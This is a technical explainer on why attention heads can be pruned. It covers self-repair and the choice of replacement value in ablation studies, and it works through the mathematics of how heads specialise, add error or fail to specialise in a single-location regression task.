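*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) measured compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model. The researchers gave the model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, and replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. When that layer was in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the resulting drop in the answer's logit. At that rate, a layer that originally contributed 1 to the logit would show a measured loss of only 0.3.

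Part of the restoration came from later attention layers contributing more. The rest came from feed-forward layers that normally weaken the leading answer but now did so less. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups arise from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

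Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads on general text. They compared the head's *direct effect*, meaning what its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later components, with the change in that logit after removal:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Measurements over a million tokens showed self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that the model sometimes did better without the head.

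Some of it involves no other head at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides its final vector by a factor $S$ proportional to the vector's size. Removing a helpful head tends to shrink the vector, so the division magnifies everything that remains. With $S'$ as the factor after removal,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

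If the correct token has a logit of 15, the head has a direct effect of 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$. Without rescaling, the logit would fall by 0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they have strong reservations about the precision of this figure.

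### What to put in the head's place

An experimenter who removes a head has to put something in its place. *Zero ablation* puts in a vector of zeros, *mean ablation* the head's average output over many inputs, and *resample ablation* its output on a different input. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose head A outputs 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 on three inputs, and head B outputs −1, 0 and 1. The average size of the change is then:

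| Replacement | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5.00 | 0.67 |
| Mean | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Another input's output | 0.13 | 1.33 |

Zero ablation makes head A look far more important, although its output is nearly constant and carries little information about the input. Later layers may depend on that constant. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation for this reason, after zero ablation gave them noisy results.

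Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Removing a component deletes information, but the replacement value can also disrupt later layers if it doesn't fit the rest of the input. To limit the second kind, they search for the constant that does the least harm. For the median component on the task with the two names, the loss with this constant was 11% of the loss with zeros, 18% of the loss with resampling and 33% of the loss with the mean. Most of the loss under zero ablation therefore came from the zeros themselves, not from the deleted information.

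They also compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from a more careful method, which uses the head's output on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for the best constant.

Michel and colleagues, Sok and colleagues, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues all removed heads by setting their outputs to zero. If zeroing usually exaggerates the damage, more heads may be dispensable than these studies found. But zeroing can also hide damage. Rushing and Nanda examined one head of Pythia-160M on the tokens where it helped most. Zeroing the head shrank the final vector on all of these tokens, while resampling shrank it on 91%. For another head, zeroing sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

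The choice of replacement value matters even more in the reverse experiment, which keeps a small set of components and replaces all the others. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampling. Zeros did better because they also removed the components that opposed the prediction.

Mean ablation is probably the fairest way to look for heads that only add noise. It removes the part of a head's output that varies from input to input and keeps the constant part that later layers have adapted to. If the varying part is pure noise, performance should improve.

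### Spare capacity

Why would a trained layer have heads to spare in the first place? Adler offers an explanation based on storage. Suppose a layer has to store $m'$ relations among $m$ tokens, each of the form "from this token, attend to that one", and must find the right ones in any context. The resource is the total key dimension $D_K = H d_k$, the number of heads times the length of each head's key vectors. With token vectors of length $d$, Adler proves that any such layer needs at least

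$$D_K \ge c\,\frac{m'}{d}\,\log\frac{m^2}{m'}$$

for some constant $c$. Storing twice as many relations takes nearly twice the key dimension or more, depending on whether the number of tokens grows as well.

Adler argues for many small heads because, once there are many more tokens than vector components, interference grows with the number of relations per head. Dividing the relations among the heads is a form of specialisation, since each head handles its own share. In Adler's experiments with single layers, performance rose sharply once $D_K$ passed a threshold close to the predicted one. A layer well above its threshold has spare capacity, which Adler considers consistent with the pruning results. This would also explain why performance holds up at first as heads are pruned and then drops steeply.

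Spare capacity alone, however, doesn't explain why heads can be removed without retraining. Suppose a layer has eight heads with keys of length 64, so that $D_K = 512$, and the task needs a $D_K$ of only 300. Five heads would be enough if they stored everything. But if training has spread the relations evenly over all eight, without copies, deleting three heads deletes three eighths of the relations. The other five have room for them but don't contain them. Spare capacity therefore accounts best for results like those of Voita and colleagues, who continued training while they pruned. Michel and colleagues did no retraining, so either the remaining heads already held copies of whatever the tests required, or the tests made little use of the lost relations.

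## How misdirected heads add error to an averaged output

For the single-location task, a short calculation gives exactly what a head adds to the output while it is in place, because the error depends only on how the heads' combined weight is distributed across the tokens. Removal tests don't measure this contribution directly.

### One relevant token at an unknown position

Marion, Biau and colleagues introduced the task with one feature and one head in *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (2024). They were motivated by language, where a single word can decide whether a sentence is positive or negative, and its position changes from text to text. The relevant token differs from the others along a hidden direction, and the model has to find that token and compute one number from it. Linear predictors do no better than always answering zero, because the relevant position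 varies between inputs. A simplified attention layer approaches the lowest error any method could achieve.

Sagitova and colleagues extend this to several features and several heads. They draw $F$ hidden directions $k^*_1, \dots, k^*_F$ at random, each a vector of $D$ components with length close to 1, and use the same directions for every sequence. For each sequence of $L$ tokens, they choose a relevant position $\epsilon$ at random and a weight $\theta_f$ for each direction. The tokens are then

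$$X_\ell = z_\ell \;\;(\ell \neq \epsilon), \qquad X_\epsilon = z_\epsilon + \hat{k}, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_{f=1}^{F} \theta_f k^*_f$$

where every $z_\ell$ is pure noise with variance 1 in each component. The model has to output the whole vector $X_\epsilon$, including its noise.

The signal $\hat{k}$ therefore only marks the token. Some of the simulations use $D = 10{,}000$ and a signal whose squared length is about 4, while the noise in each token has a squared length of about 10,000, so the relevant token cannot be found by its size. But the noise along any single direction has a standard deviation of only 1, and the signal has a length of about 2, so a head that has learned the signal's direction has a fair chance of finding the token.

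The query in this model does not depend on the sequence. Sagitova and colleagues compare this to the decoder of DETR, an object-detection model in which each query stands for an object and the tokens are image patches. Because the query is fixed, each head needs only one learned key vector $k_h$. The score of token $\ell$ is $k_h \cdot X_\ell$, and the layer combines the heads with equal weights.

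### Two types of signal

Sagitova and colleagues mainly use two distributions for the weights $\theta_f$.

- In the *flipping spike* with two features, the first weight is always $\sqrt{\nu_1}$ and the second is $+\sqrt{\nu_2}$ or $-\sqrt{\nu_2}$ with equal probability. With more than two features, each sequence contains exactly one of them, chosen at random and always with the weight $+\sqrt{\nu}$.
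- In the *Gaussian* signal, each weight $\theta_f$ is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance $\nu_f$. The signal is *isotropic* if all the variances are equal.

The numbers $\nu$ set the strength of the signal. A signal and its exact opposite are equally likely under the Gaussian distribution, but under the flipping spike the opposite of a possible signal never occurs, because at least one part of the signal keeps its sign. This difference determines whether standard softmax can avoid misdirected heads.

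### Lost signal and injected noise

Let $a_\ell = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h a_{h\ell}$ be the average weight that the heads give to token $\ell$. The output is $\sum_\ell a_\ell X_\ell$, so it misses the target by

$$X_\epsilon - \sum_{\ell} a_\ell X_\ell = (1 - a_\epsilon)\,X_\epsilon - \sum_{\ell \neq \epsilon} a_\ell X_\ell$$

The error is the squared length of this vector divided by $D$. When $D$ is large, each token's squared length divided by $D$ is close to 1. The dot product of two different tokens, divided by $D$, is typically around $1/\sqrt{D}$, or 0.01 for $D = 10{,}000$, so the cross terms disappear. (The weights depend on the tokens too, but only through a handful of directions out of $D$, which makes no difference in the limit.) What remains is

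$$\mathcal{E} = (1 - a_\epsilon)^2 + \sum_{\ell \neq \epsilon} a_\ell^2$$

averaged over sequences. The first term is lost signal, the part of the relevant token that fails to reach the output. The second is injected noise from the irrelevant tokens.

An output of all zeros has an error of 1, and the plain average of five tokens has an error of 0.8. Returning a single wrong token gives an error of 2, so one misdirected head on its own can be worse than an output of all zeros. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) uses the same task but includes a factor of 1/2 in the error, so its values are half as large for the same weights.

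Under standard softmax the two terms are tied together. The average weights sum to 1, so any weight missing from the relevant token must land on irrelevant ones. If the missing weight is $u = 1 - a_\epsilon$, the injected noise is smallest when $u$ spreads evenly over the $L - 1$ irrelevant tokens and largest when all of it falls on one of them. Hence

$$\frac{L}{L-1}\,u^2 \;\le\; (1 - a_\epsilon)^2 + \sum_{\ell \neq \epsilon} a_\ell^2 \;\le\; 2u^2$$

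The noise can at most double the damage from the lost signal.

### Eight heads, four of them off target

The table gives the error for a layer of eight heads and a sequence of five tokens. Four heads put all their weight on the relevant token, and the behaviour of the other four varies. The values follow from the error formula and do not come from the paper by Sagitova and colleagues.

| The other four heads | Weight on relevant token | Lost signal | Injected noise | Error |
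|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all five tokens | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Each pick a random irrelevant token | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| All pick the same irrelevant token | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Absent, no rescaling | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Absent, remaining output doubled | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The noise in the second row is an average over the heads' random choices. If $n_\ell$ heads pick token $\ell$, the injected noise is $\sum_\ell n_\ell^2 / 64$. The sum equals 4, one for each head, plus one for every ordered pair of different heads that pick the same token. There are 12 ordered pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/4, so the expected sum is $4 + 12/4 = 7$ and the expected noise is $7/64 \approx 0.11$.

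The effect of removing misdirected heads depends on whether the remaining heads are rescaled. Removing the four heads that each pick a random token lowers the error from 0.36 to 0.25 if the remaining heads keep their factor of 1/8, and to 0 if their output is doubled. Removing four heads that spread their weight evenly raises the error from 0.20 to 0.25 without rescaling, because these heads were still passing on a fifth of the relevant token. Setting their outputs to zero without rescaling the rest would therefore make them look useful.

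Removing a single head is even less informative. When four of the eight heads pick at random, deleting one of them without rescaling lowers the error only from 0.36 to 0.32. Rescaling the other seven lowers it to 0.28. Deleting one of the four on-target heads and rescaling raises the error to 0.47, even though the other three return the same vector. Duplicates of a good head are therefore useful here, as Adler suggests, because they dilute the misdirected heads.

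Pruning can also fail to reveal the noise when some heads are duplicates. Sagitova and colleagues pruned their own trained models, removing heads one at a time and rescaling the output after each removal. With eight heads and four features, they could remove about four heads without a significant loss. Suppose the eight heads form four identical pairs. Deleting one head from each pair and doubling the output of the rest leaves every average weight $a_\ell$ unchanged. The error also stays the same, including any part that comes from misdirected heads, so a noisy layer can have many removable heads whose removal doesn't reduce the noise.

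How a misdirected head distributes its weight depends on the length of its key vector, which equals the standard deviation of the noise in its scores. Suppose the signal strength is 10, which gives the signal a length of about 3.2, and an aligned head gives the relevant token a score of about 6, as in the earlier example with scores 6, 0, 0, 0, 0. The key vector must then have a length of about 1.9. With that much noise, the four irrelevant tokens don't all score 0. At their average spacing, their scores would be about 1.95, 0.56, −0.56 and −1.95. If the signal flips and the relevant token's score drops to −6, the highest-scoring irrelevant token gets about 74% of the weight.

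A shorter key vector would spread the weight more evenly in that situation. But when the head is aligned, a key vector of length 0.5 would add only 1.6 to the relevant token's score, giving that token a weight of about 0.55 if the other scores are near 0. With a signal of moderate strength, a head that concentrates its weight on the relevant token when aligned will also concentrate it on irrelevant tokens when misdirected. The trained softmax heads of Sagitova and colleagues show this concentration on irrelevant tokens with Gaussian signals.

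### Why more heads or more data may not help

Sagitova and colleagues call the added error *persistent*. Averaging usually reduces noise, so one might expect a layer with many heads to be safe. Let $m$ be the share of heads that are misdirected, each on a random irrelevant token, and let the rest be on target. The calculation for eight heads generalises to

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{L}{L-1}\,m^2 + \frac{L-2}{L-1}\cdot\frac{m}{H}$$

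Only the second term shrinks as the number of heads grows. With five tokens and half the heads misdirected, the error is 0.36 for 8 heads, 0.34 for 16 and 0.32 for 96. It never falls below 0.31, because even with very many heads the random choices only even out to the average of the irrelevant tokens, and half of the relevant token is still missing.

Fokoué (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation*, gives a general way to see which part of an error averages away. He treats each head as an estimator of the same target and splits the expected squared error of their average into three terms:

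$$\Bigl(\frac{1}{H}\sum_h B_h\Bigr)^2 + \frac{1}{H^2}\sum_h V_h + \frac{1}{H^2}\sum_{h \neq h'} C_{hh'}$$

Here $B_h$ is the bias of head $h$, $V_h$ is its variance, and $C_{hh'}$ is the covariance between two heads. If all heads are independent and equally noisy, the covariance term is zero and the variance term falls as $1/H$. Averaging does not shrink the bias term when every head has the same bias.

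For the eight heads, we treat the sequence as fixed and only the choices of the four misdirected heads as random. On average, a misdirected head returns the mean of the four irrelevant tokens, which has a squared error of $1 + 1/4 = 1.25$ per dimension. Since half the heads have this bias, it contributes $0.25 \times 1.25 \approx 0.31$ to the error of the averaged output. The variance adds another 0.05. If the heads choose independently, the covariance is 0 and the total is 0.36. If all four always pick the same token, the covariance adds 0.14 and the total is 0.50. This happens when the heads have the same key vector, because they compute the same scores from the same noise.

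Fokoué argues that error falls as the heads' key matrices become more nearly orthogonal, and that this is why heads specialise. In the single-location task, orthogonality would remove only the smaller part of the error, because misdirected heads with orthogonal key vectors may pick their wrong tokens independently but still share the bias of 0.31. Diversity is also not valuable in itself, since the error is zero when all eight heads attend to the relevant token and have no diversity. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) similarly concludes, for ensembles in general, that diversity trades off against bias and variance and should not simply be maximised.

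More training data helps only if the heads are off target because they have seen too little data. Catteau and colleagues train the same averaged heads on data sets of fixed size and find that the heads specialise only above a critical number of sequences, relative to $D$, so more data can help below that number. Sagitova and colleagues use fresh sequences at every training step, so their models minimise the error on the whole distribution and have no fixed data set to overfit. If error remains because no choice of key vectors can keep every head on target for every signal, more sequences will not remove it.

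### A floor for standard softmax

Standard softmax does not have this problem when there is a single hidden direction with a fixed sign. Given a sequence, the probability that token $\ell$ is the relevant one is proportional to $e^{\sqrt{\nu}\,k^* \cdot X_\ell}$, and a softmax head with key vector $\sqrt{\nu}\,k^*$ computes exactly these probabilities. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) proves that one such head reaches the lowest error that any method could achieve.

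If a signal and its opposite can both occur, however, Sagitova and colleagues prove that the error of standard softmax stays above some positive constant for every choice of key vectors, even when each head is given a fixed output weight. On their poster for the paper, they state the condition geometrically: softmax can reach zero error only if all the possible signals lie in one half of the space.

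The paper does not give a value for the constant. The following derivation, which is not in the paper, gives one for the case where a signal and its opposite are equally likely.

Let $c = k_h \cdot \hat{k}$ be the amount that the signal adds to the relevant token's score in head $h$. If the signal reverses, it adds $-c$ instead. One of the two amounts is zero or negative. If the signal adds exactly 0, the relevant token's score has the same distribution as all the others, and its mean weight is $1/L$. A negative amount can only lower that. For the other sign, the weight is at most 1. Averaged over the two signs, the head's mean weight on the relevant token is therefore at most

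$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{L}\right) = \frac{L+1}{2L}$$

This holds for every head, so it also holds for their average. The missing weight $u$ is then at least $(L-1)/(2L)$ on average. The error on each sequence is at least $\frac{L}{L-1}u^2$, and the mean of $u^2$ is at least the square of the mean of $u$. It follows that

$$\mathcal{E} \;\ge\; \frac{L}{L-1}\left(\frac{L-1}{2L}\right)^2 = \frac{L-1}{4L}$$

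For five tokens, this is 0.20. It applies to any number of heads and any strength of signal.

The true floor is higher, because no head can have a weight of 1 for one sign and still keep $1/L$ for the other. Suppose there were only one irrelevant token. The relevant token's weight would then depend only on the difference between the two scores, $c + \delta$, where $\delta$ is noise that is equally likely to be positive or negative. Reversing the signal and the noise turns this difference into $-c - \delta$, which swaps the weights of the two tokens. The relevant token's weights in the two cases sum to 1, so the mean weight is exactly 1/2. Extra irrelevant tokens can only take weight away. The mean of $u$ is therefore at least 1/2, and

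$$\mathcal{E} \;\ge\; \frac{L}{4(L-1)}$$

which is 0.31 for five tokens. A layer can get arbitrarily close to this value when there is one hidden direction with a random sign and the signal is very strong. Half the heads align with each sign, and their key vectors are short enough for the misdirected half to spread its weight evenly over the irrelevant tokens. The simulations agree with the existence of a floor. For isotropic Gaussian signals, Sagitova and colleagues find that the error of standard softmax levels off as the signal gets stronger.

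The error floor does not apply to the flipping spike. With two features, every signal contains the constant direction, so a head can stay aligned with both versions of the signal if the constant part adds more to its score than the flipping part can subtract. The head in the earlier example, whose score dropped from 6 to −6, had no constant part in its key vector. With more than two features, a head can use the sum of all $F$ directions as its key vector and respond to whichever feature is present.

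Such a general-purpose head responds to every feature, but with a lower signal-to-noise ratio than a specialised head has for its own feature. If the signal strength is 10 and there are four features, a head tuned to one feature gets a signal 3.2 times the noise when that feature is present and no signal otherwise. A head that uses the sum of the four directions gets a signal 1.6 times the noise whichever feature is present. If the signal is strong enough, the lower ratio hardly matters and the error can approach zero. Which solution the heads reach depends on training.

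### When one sign is rare

The floor is lower when one sign is more common than the other. Let the common sign have probability $p$. By the same argument as before, each head's mean weights on the relevant token under the two signs sum to at most 1. If the average over heads is $A$ for the common sign, it is at most $1 - A$ for the rare one, and the error is at least

$$\frac{L}{L-1}\Bigl[\,p\,(1-A)^2 + (1-p)\,A^2\Bigr] \;\ge\; \frac{L}{L-1}\,p\,(1-p)$$

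The value is lowest at $A = p$. With a very strong signal, the best layer divides its heads in proportion to how often each sign occurs.

Suppose there are five tokens and ten heads, and the common sign occurs in nine sequences out of ten. The best division has nine heads aligned with the common sign and one with the rare sign. If misdirected heads spread their weight evenly over the irrelevant tokens, deleting the tenth head and rescaling the others has the following effect:

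| | Common sign | Rare sign | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten heads | 0.0125 | 1.0125 | 0.1125 |
| Tenth head deleted | 0 | 1.25 | 0.125 |

Deleting the tenth head removes all the error on nine sequences out of ten, but the average error rises slightly. To bring the error to zero on every sequence, the layer would have to turn off the tenth head when the sign is common and the other nine when it is rare, and rescale the output each time.

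## How heads come to specialise, and when they do not

In the single-location task, the error depends on where the heads' key vectors point at the end of training. The architecture does not assign particular features to particular heads. The heads start out interchangeable, so any specialisation has to come from small random differences between them.

### Interchangeable heads

Swapping two heads in a layer that averages its heads doesn't change the output, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The same is true in a full-size Transformer if each head's block of the output matrix moves with it. For two heads with key vectors $k_1$ and $k_2$, the loss therefore satisfies $\mathcal{L}(k_1, k_2) = \mathcal{L}(k_2, k_1)$, so its gradients with respect to $k_1$ and $k_2$ are equal wherever $k_1 = k_2$.

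Two heads with the same key vector get the same update at every step, so they stay identical. Random batches don't separate them, because both heads are trained on the same batch. Sagitova and colleagues prove a broader version for gradient descent on the average loss. Heads that are equally aligned with every feature stay equally aligned, even if their key vectors differ in directions unrelated to the features, as long as those differences affect all heads alike.

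Random initial weights give each head a slightly different alignment, and the noise in finite batches adds to the differences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, describes head specialisation as a form of *symmetry breaking*, the physics term for equivalent parts becoming different.

If heads are interchangeable, which head takes on which role should be arbitrary. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) tests this on Open-Sora, a model that generates video. Across training runs, specialised heads kept appearing in the first block of temporal attention, which links the frames of a video. But the heads that specialised within that block in one run matched those in another no more often than chance.

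### Two kinds of overlap

A layer with two heads and $D = 10{,}000$ has 20,000 weights in its key vectors. Sagitova and colleagues reduce these to a handful of numbers:

$$m_{hf} = k_h \cdot k^*_f, \qquad q_{hh'} = k_h \cdot k_{h'}$$

The overlap $m_{hf}$ measures how well head $h$ aligns with feature $f$. If $m_{hf}$ is 2 and the feature has weight 1.4 in a sequence, the feature adds 2.8 to the relevant token's score in that head. The overlap $q_{hh'}$ compares two heads, and $q_{hh}$ is the squared length of a head's own key vector. With two heads and two features, there are four values of $m$ and three distinct values of $q$.

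When $D$ is large, the error depends on the key vectors only through these seven numbers. Sagitova and colleagues derive equations for how these numbers change during training, and simulations at $D = 10{,}000$ closely match the equations.

A random vector of length 1 in 10,000 dimensions typically has an overlap of about $1/\sqrt{D} = 0.01$ with any given feature. Training therefore starts with every $m_{hf}$ near zero.

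### First together, then apart

The two phases of training are easiest to see with the flipping spike, in which one feature is always present with the same sign and the other changes sign at random. Sagitova and colleagues trained two softmax heads on sequences of ten tokens, with both features at strength 2. They measured time as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

By time 1, whatever the value of $D$, both heads have begun to align with the constant feature. Aligning with it helps on every sequence, so the gradient points in the same direction for both heads from the start. During this phase the heads are practically copies of each other, and neither has any noticeable overlap with the flipping feature.

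The two heads separate only around time 10, when one develops a positive overlap with the flipping feature and the other a negative one. Each is then tuned to one of the two possible signals. Sagitova and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.02 and 10,000 new sequences per step, so time 1 is 50 steps, or half a million sequences, and time 10 is 500 steps, or five million sequences.

The time until the heads separate provably grows like $\log D$. The proof requires a weak constant feature and short initial key vectors, which keep the heads close to their starting point until they separate. In simulations, the same two phases appear even when these conditions don't hold.

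With Gaussian signals, the average signal is zero and there is no common direction to learn. The overlaps then stay near zero until the heads separate.

### Why the heads separate

Take two softmax heads, five tokens and one Gaussian feature of strength 2, and let $a$ and $b$ be the heads' overlaps with the feature. For short key vectors, the coefficients that Sagitova and colleagues derive give an error of approximately

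$$\mathcal{E} \approx 0.8 + 0.056\,(a+b)^2 - 0.096\,(a^2+b^2)$$

The constant 0.8 is the error of the plain average of five tokens. The last term falls when either head picks up the feature, whatever the sign of its overlap. The middle term grows when both heads move in the same direction. In terms of the sum $s = a + b$ and the difference $d = a - b$, the formula becomes

$$\mathcal{E} \approx 0.8 + 0.008\,s^2 - 0.048\,d^2$$

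The starting point $a = b = 0$ is therefore a *saddle*: the error rises if the heads move together and falls if they move apart. Two heads on the same side are either both on target or both off target, but with heads on opposite sides, one is always on target. Because the error is quadratic, missing half the signal every time gives a lower average error than missing all of it half the time.

The gradient is zero at the saddle and tiny close to it. Gradient descent makes the difference grow as $d(\tau) = d(0)\,e^{0.192\,\tau}$, so it takes about 16 units of time to grow from 0.01 to 0.2. If $D$ is 100 times larger, the initial difference is ten times smaller, and reaching 0.2 takes about 28 units. The time grows logarithmically with $D$ because multiplying $D$ by a given factor always adds the same amount of time.

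For softmax heads, the growth rate in this approximation is

$$c = \frac{2\,(L-1)(L-2)}{L^3}\cdot\frac{\nu}{H}$$

A feature of strength 8 grows four times as fast as one of strength 2. With a feature this strong, moving both heads in the same direction also lowers the error. But the difference between the heads grows more than twice as fast as their sum (0.77 against 0.35), so they still separate.

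### How sharp is the transition?

Researchers often describe the sudden appearance of specialised heads as a phase transition. Sagitova and colleagues conjecture that it is one in the strict sense in their model. The heads separate at a time $\tau^s$ of about $\log(\sqrt{D}/\eta)/c$, where $\eta$ is the typical length of the initial key vectors. The conjecture is that $\tau^s$ divided by $\log(\sqrt{D}/\eta)$ approaches a fixed value as $D$ grows, whatever the random start and whatever threshold defines "separated". Sagitova and colleagues support this with a heuristic argument and simulations with 100 runs per setting, but have not proved it.

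Even if the conjecture is true, a larger $D$ doesn't make the change itself faster. An overlap takes about $2.3/c$ to grow tenfold, regardless of $D$. A larger $D$ only lengthens the wait beforehand, so the change looks sharper when time is scaled to the wait. This sharpening increases slowly with $D$. Even with $D = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 1$, the overlap has to grow about a hundredfold, and the last tenfold increase takes half of the total time.

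Sagitova and colleagues also tried less artificial data. Each sequence had five patches of noise, one of which also contained a handwritten MNIST digit. As they shortened the initial key vectors, the rescaled specialisation time converged to a particular value for each digit.

### Strong features first

When several features differ in strength, the overlaps grow one feature at a time. The error stays nearly flat while the layer is near a saddle, drops when the heads pick up the strongest remaining feature, and flattens near the next saddle. Sagitova and colleagues prove this only for the first escape from a saddle. For the later stages, they rely on a partial expansion of the error and numerical solutions of their equations. The heads learn features of equal strength at the same time.

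The heads don't always divide evenly at first. With eight heads, five might initially lean towards the positive sign of a feature and three towards the negative. In the numerical solutions, some heads later switch sides, and the final split is even. Switching may reduce the error only slightly. For a single very strong feature and five tokens, the formula for heads aligned with two opposite signs gives an error of 0.33 for a five-to-three split and 0.31 for an even one.

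### Mixtures and single features

Every softmax head learns the first feature, half with a positive sign and half with a negative sign. The same heads then learn the second feature, so the two features aren't split between separate groups of heads. Sagitova and colleagues show with an expansion that the second feature tends to grow in a pattern that also sums to zero over the heads and is orthogonal to the first pattern. With four heads, the first pattern is (+, +, −, −) and the second is (+, −, +, −), so each head has a different combination of signs.

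With Bayes-softmax, where confident heads reduce the influence of the others, heads tend to learn single features instead. The table illustrates both tendencies with four heads and two features.

| Head | Softmax: feature 1, feature 2 | Bayes-softmax: feature 1, feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +, + | +, 0 |
| 2 | +, − | −, 0 |
| 3 | −, + | 0, + |
| 4 | −, − | 0, − |

With $F$ features there are $2^F$ combinations of signs, and eight softmax heads trained on three features learned all eight combinations. Similarly, in the digit experiment, each of ten softmax heads learned a key vector that blended several digits, while the Bayes-softmax heads showed clearly distinct digits.

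A simple case suggests why mixtures suit softmax. Suppose feature 1 is much stronger than feature 2, so that most signals point almost exactly along feature 1 or against it. When the sign is positive, the two mixed heads with a plus for feature 1 attend to the relevant token and the other two are misdirected. In the single-feature arrangement, only one head attends to the relevant token, one is misdirected, and the two heads for feature 2 receive almost no signal. Suppose those two spread their weight evenly over five tokens, while the first head puts all its weight on the relevant one. The average weight on the relevant token is then 0.35, against 0.5 for the mixtures. The two feature 2 heads dilute the output of the softmax layer, whereas under Bayes-softmax they would have little influence.

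A softmax head can be specialised, meaning that no other head has the same alignment, without representing any single feature of the data, which matters for interpreting trained models.

### When data runs short

So far, every training step has used new sequences. Catteau and colleagues instead fix a set of $N$ sequences and look for the key vectors that minimise the training error plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_h \lVert k_h\rVert^2$, which discourages long key vectors. They study how the best solution depends on the amount of data relative to the dimension, $\alpha = N/D$. For example, 10,000 sequences at $D = 2{,}000$ give $\alpha = 5$.

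For the flipping spike with two heads, they find three kinds of solution:

| Phase | Overlap with constant feature | Overlap with flipping feature | Distance between the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads alike | Equal and positive | Zero for both | Zero |
| Heads that differ only by fitting noise | Equal and positive | Zero for both | Positive |
| Specialised heads | Equal and positive | Equal in size, opposite in sign | Positive |

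If the penalty is large enough, the layer goes straight from the first phase to the third as $\alpha$ increases. Below a critical value of $\alpha$, more data improves only the alignment with the constant feature. Above that value, the overlaps with the flipping feature grow continuously from zero. The test error curve has a kink at the critical value.

The intermediate phase appears only when the penalty is small. In thousands of dimensions, some directions by chance pick out the relevant tokens in the training set but are useless on new sequences. The two heads lower the training error by fitting different directions of this kind. Their key vectors and attention patterns therefore differ, but neither head has learned anything about the flipping feature. So dissimilar heads in a trained model are not by themselves evidence of useful specialisation.

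When the noise-fitting solution gives the lowest training loss, it delays specialisation. With a fixed amount of data, lowering the penalty can first allow the heads to specialise and then prevent it again.

Catteau and colleagues derive these results with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that describes the typical minimum of a random loss by studying many copies of the system. They assume *replica symmetry*, meaning that all pairs of copies are related in the same way. Mathematicians have established that this assumption holds for convex problems, which have no separate local minima, but the problem here isn't convex. Training runs with $D$ between 2,000 and 6,000 agree with the predictions. Catteau and colleagues advise particular caution at small penalties, where the noise-fitting phase appears.

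### A cascade of features

Gaussian signals have no constant feature, and a layer trained on them with too little data learns nothing useful. At first, more data even raises its test error, because the heads fit noise. Catteau and colleagues then find one threshold per feature, and the layer recovers the strongest feature first. In one example, they trained four heads on two features with strengths 5 and 4, and the heads recovered them at two separate values of $\alpha$. When the strengths are equal, the two thresholds coincide.

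The order comes partly from the data. Catteau and colleagues also analyse the best possible estimator, which is given the data-generating process but must infer the feature directions from the training set. It can begin to recover a feature of strength $\nu$ once $\alpha$ exceeds $1/\nu^2$, which is 0.04 for strength 5 and 0.0625 for strength 4. Even this estimator needs more data to recover the weaker feature, and the attention layer needs more data than the estimator for both features.

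They found a similar cascade in a task with correlated tokens. They trained a Transformer to predict the next token of a synthetic sequence in which each token depended on three groups of earlier positions, some more informative than others. With larger training sets, the trained model used more of the groups, starting with the most informative.

### Critical data and critical time

Longer training on new sequences also uses more data, so a sudden change could be due to either the amount of data or the time the optimiser needs. Catteau and colleagues relate the two through the curvature $C$ of the average loss at the saddle, which measures how steeply the error falls along the first feature.

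During training, the overlap grows as $e^{C\tau}$, so the heads specialise after a time of about $\log(\sqrt{D}/\eta)/C$. With a fixed training set and a large penalty, the loss per dimension near zero changes by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\lambda - \alpha C)\,m^2$$

where $m$ is the overlap in the direction in which the error falls most steeply. For small $\alpha$ the bracket is positive, and the penalty keeps the overlap at zero. Once $\alpha$ exceeds $\lambda/C$, the bracket turns negative and the heads specialise. Dividing the critical time by $\log(\sqrt{D}/\eta)$ and the critical $\alpha$ by $\lambda$ gives the same number, $1/C$.

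For two heads, five tokens and a feature of strength 8, $C$ is about 0.38, half the growth rate of 0.77 found earlier, because Catteau and colleagues halve the error. With $D = 5{,}000$, $\lambda = 3$ and $\eta = 0.001$, the formulas give a critical time of about 29 and a critical $\alpha$ of about 7.8, or 39,000 sequences. In simulations with these settings, both transitions occurred close to the predicted values.

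The best possible estimator would begin to recover this feature at $\alpha = 1/64$, or only about 78 sequences. The threshold of 39,000 sequences marks the point where the pull of the data exceeds that of the penalty, so it has little to do with a lack of information in the data. The correspondence with training time is exact only for a large penalty, very short initial key vectors and the first feature learned. Catteau and colleagues expect the same mechanism to apply more generally, but with different values for the two thresholds.

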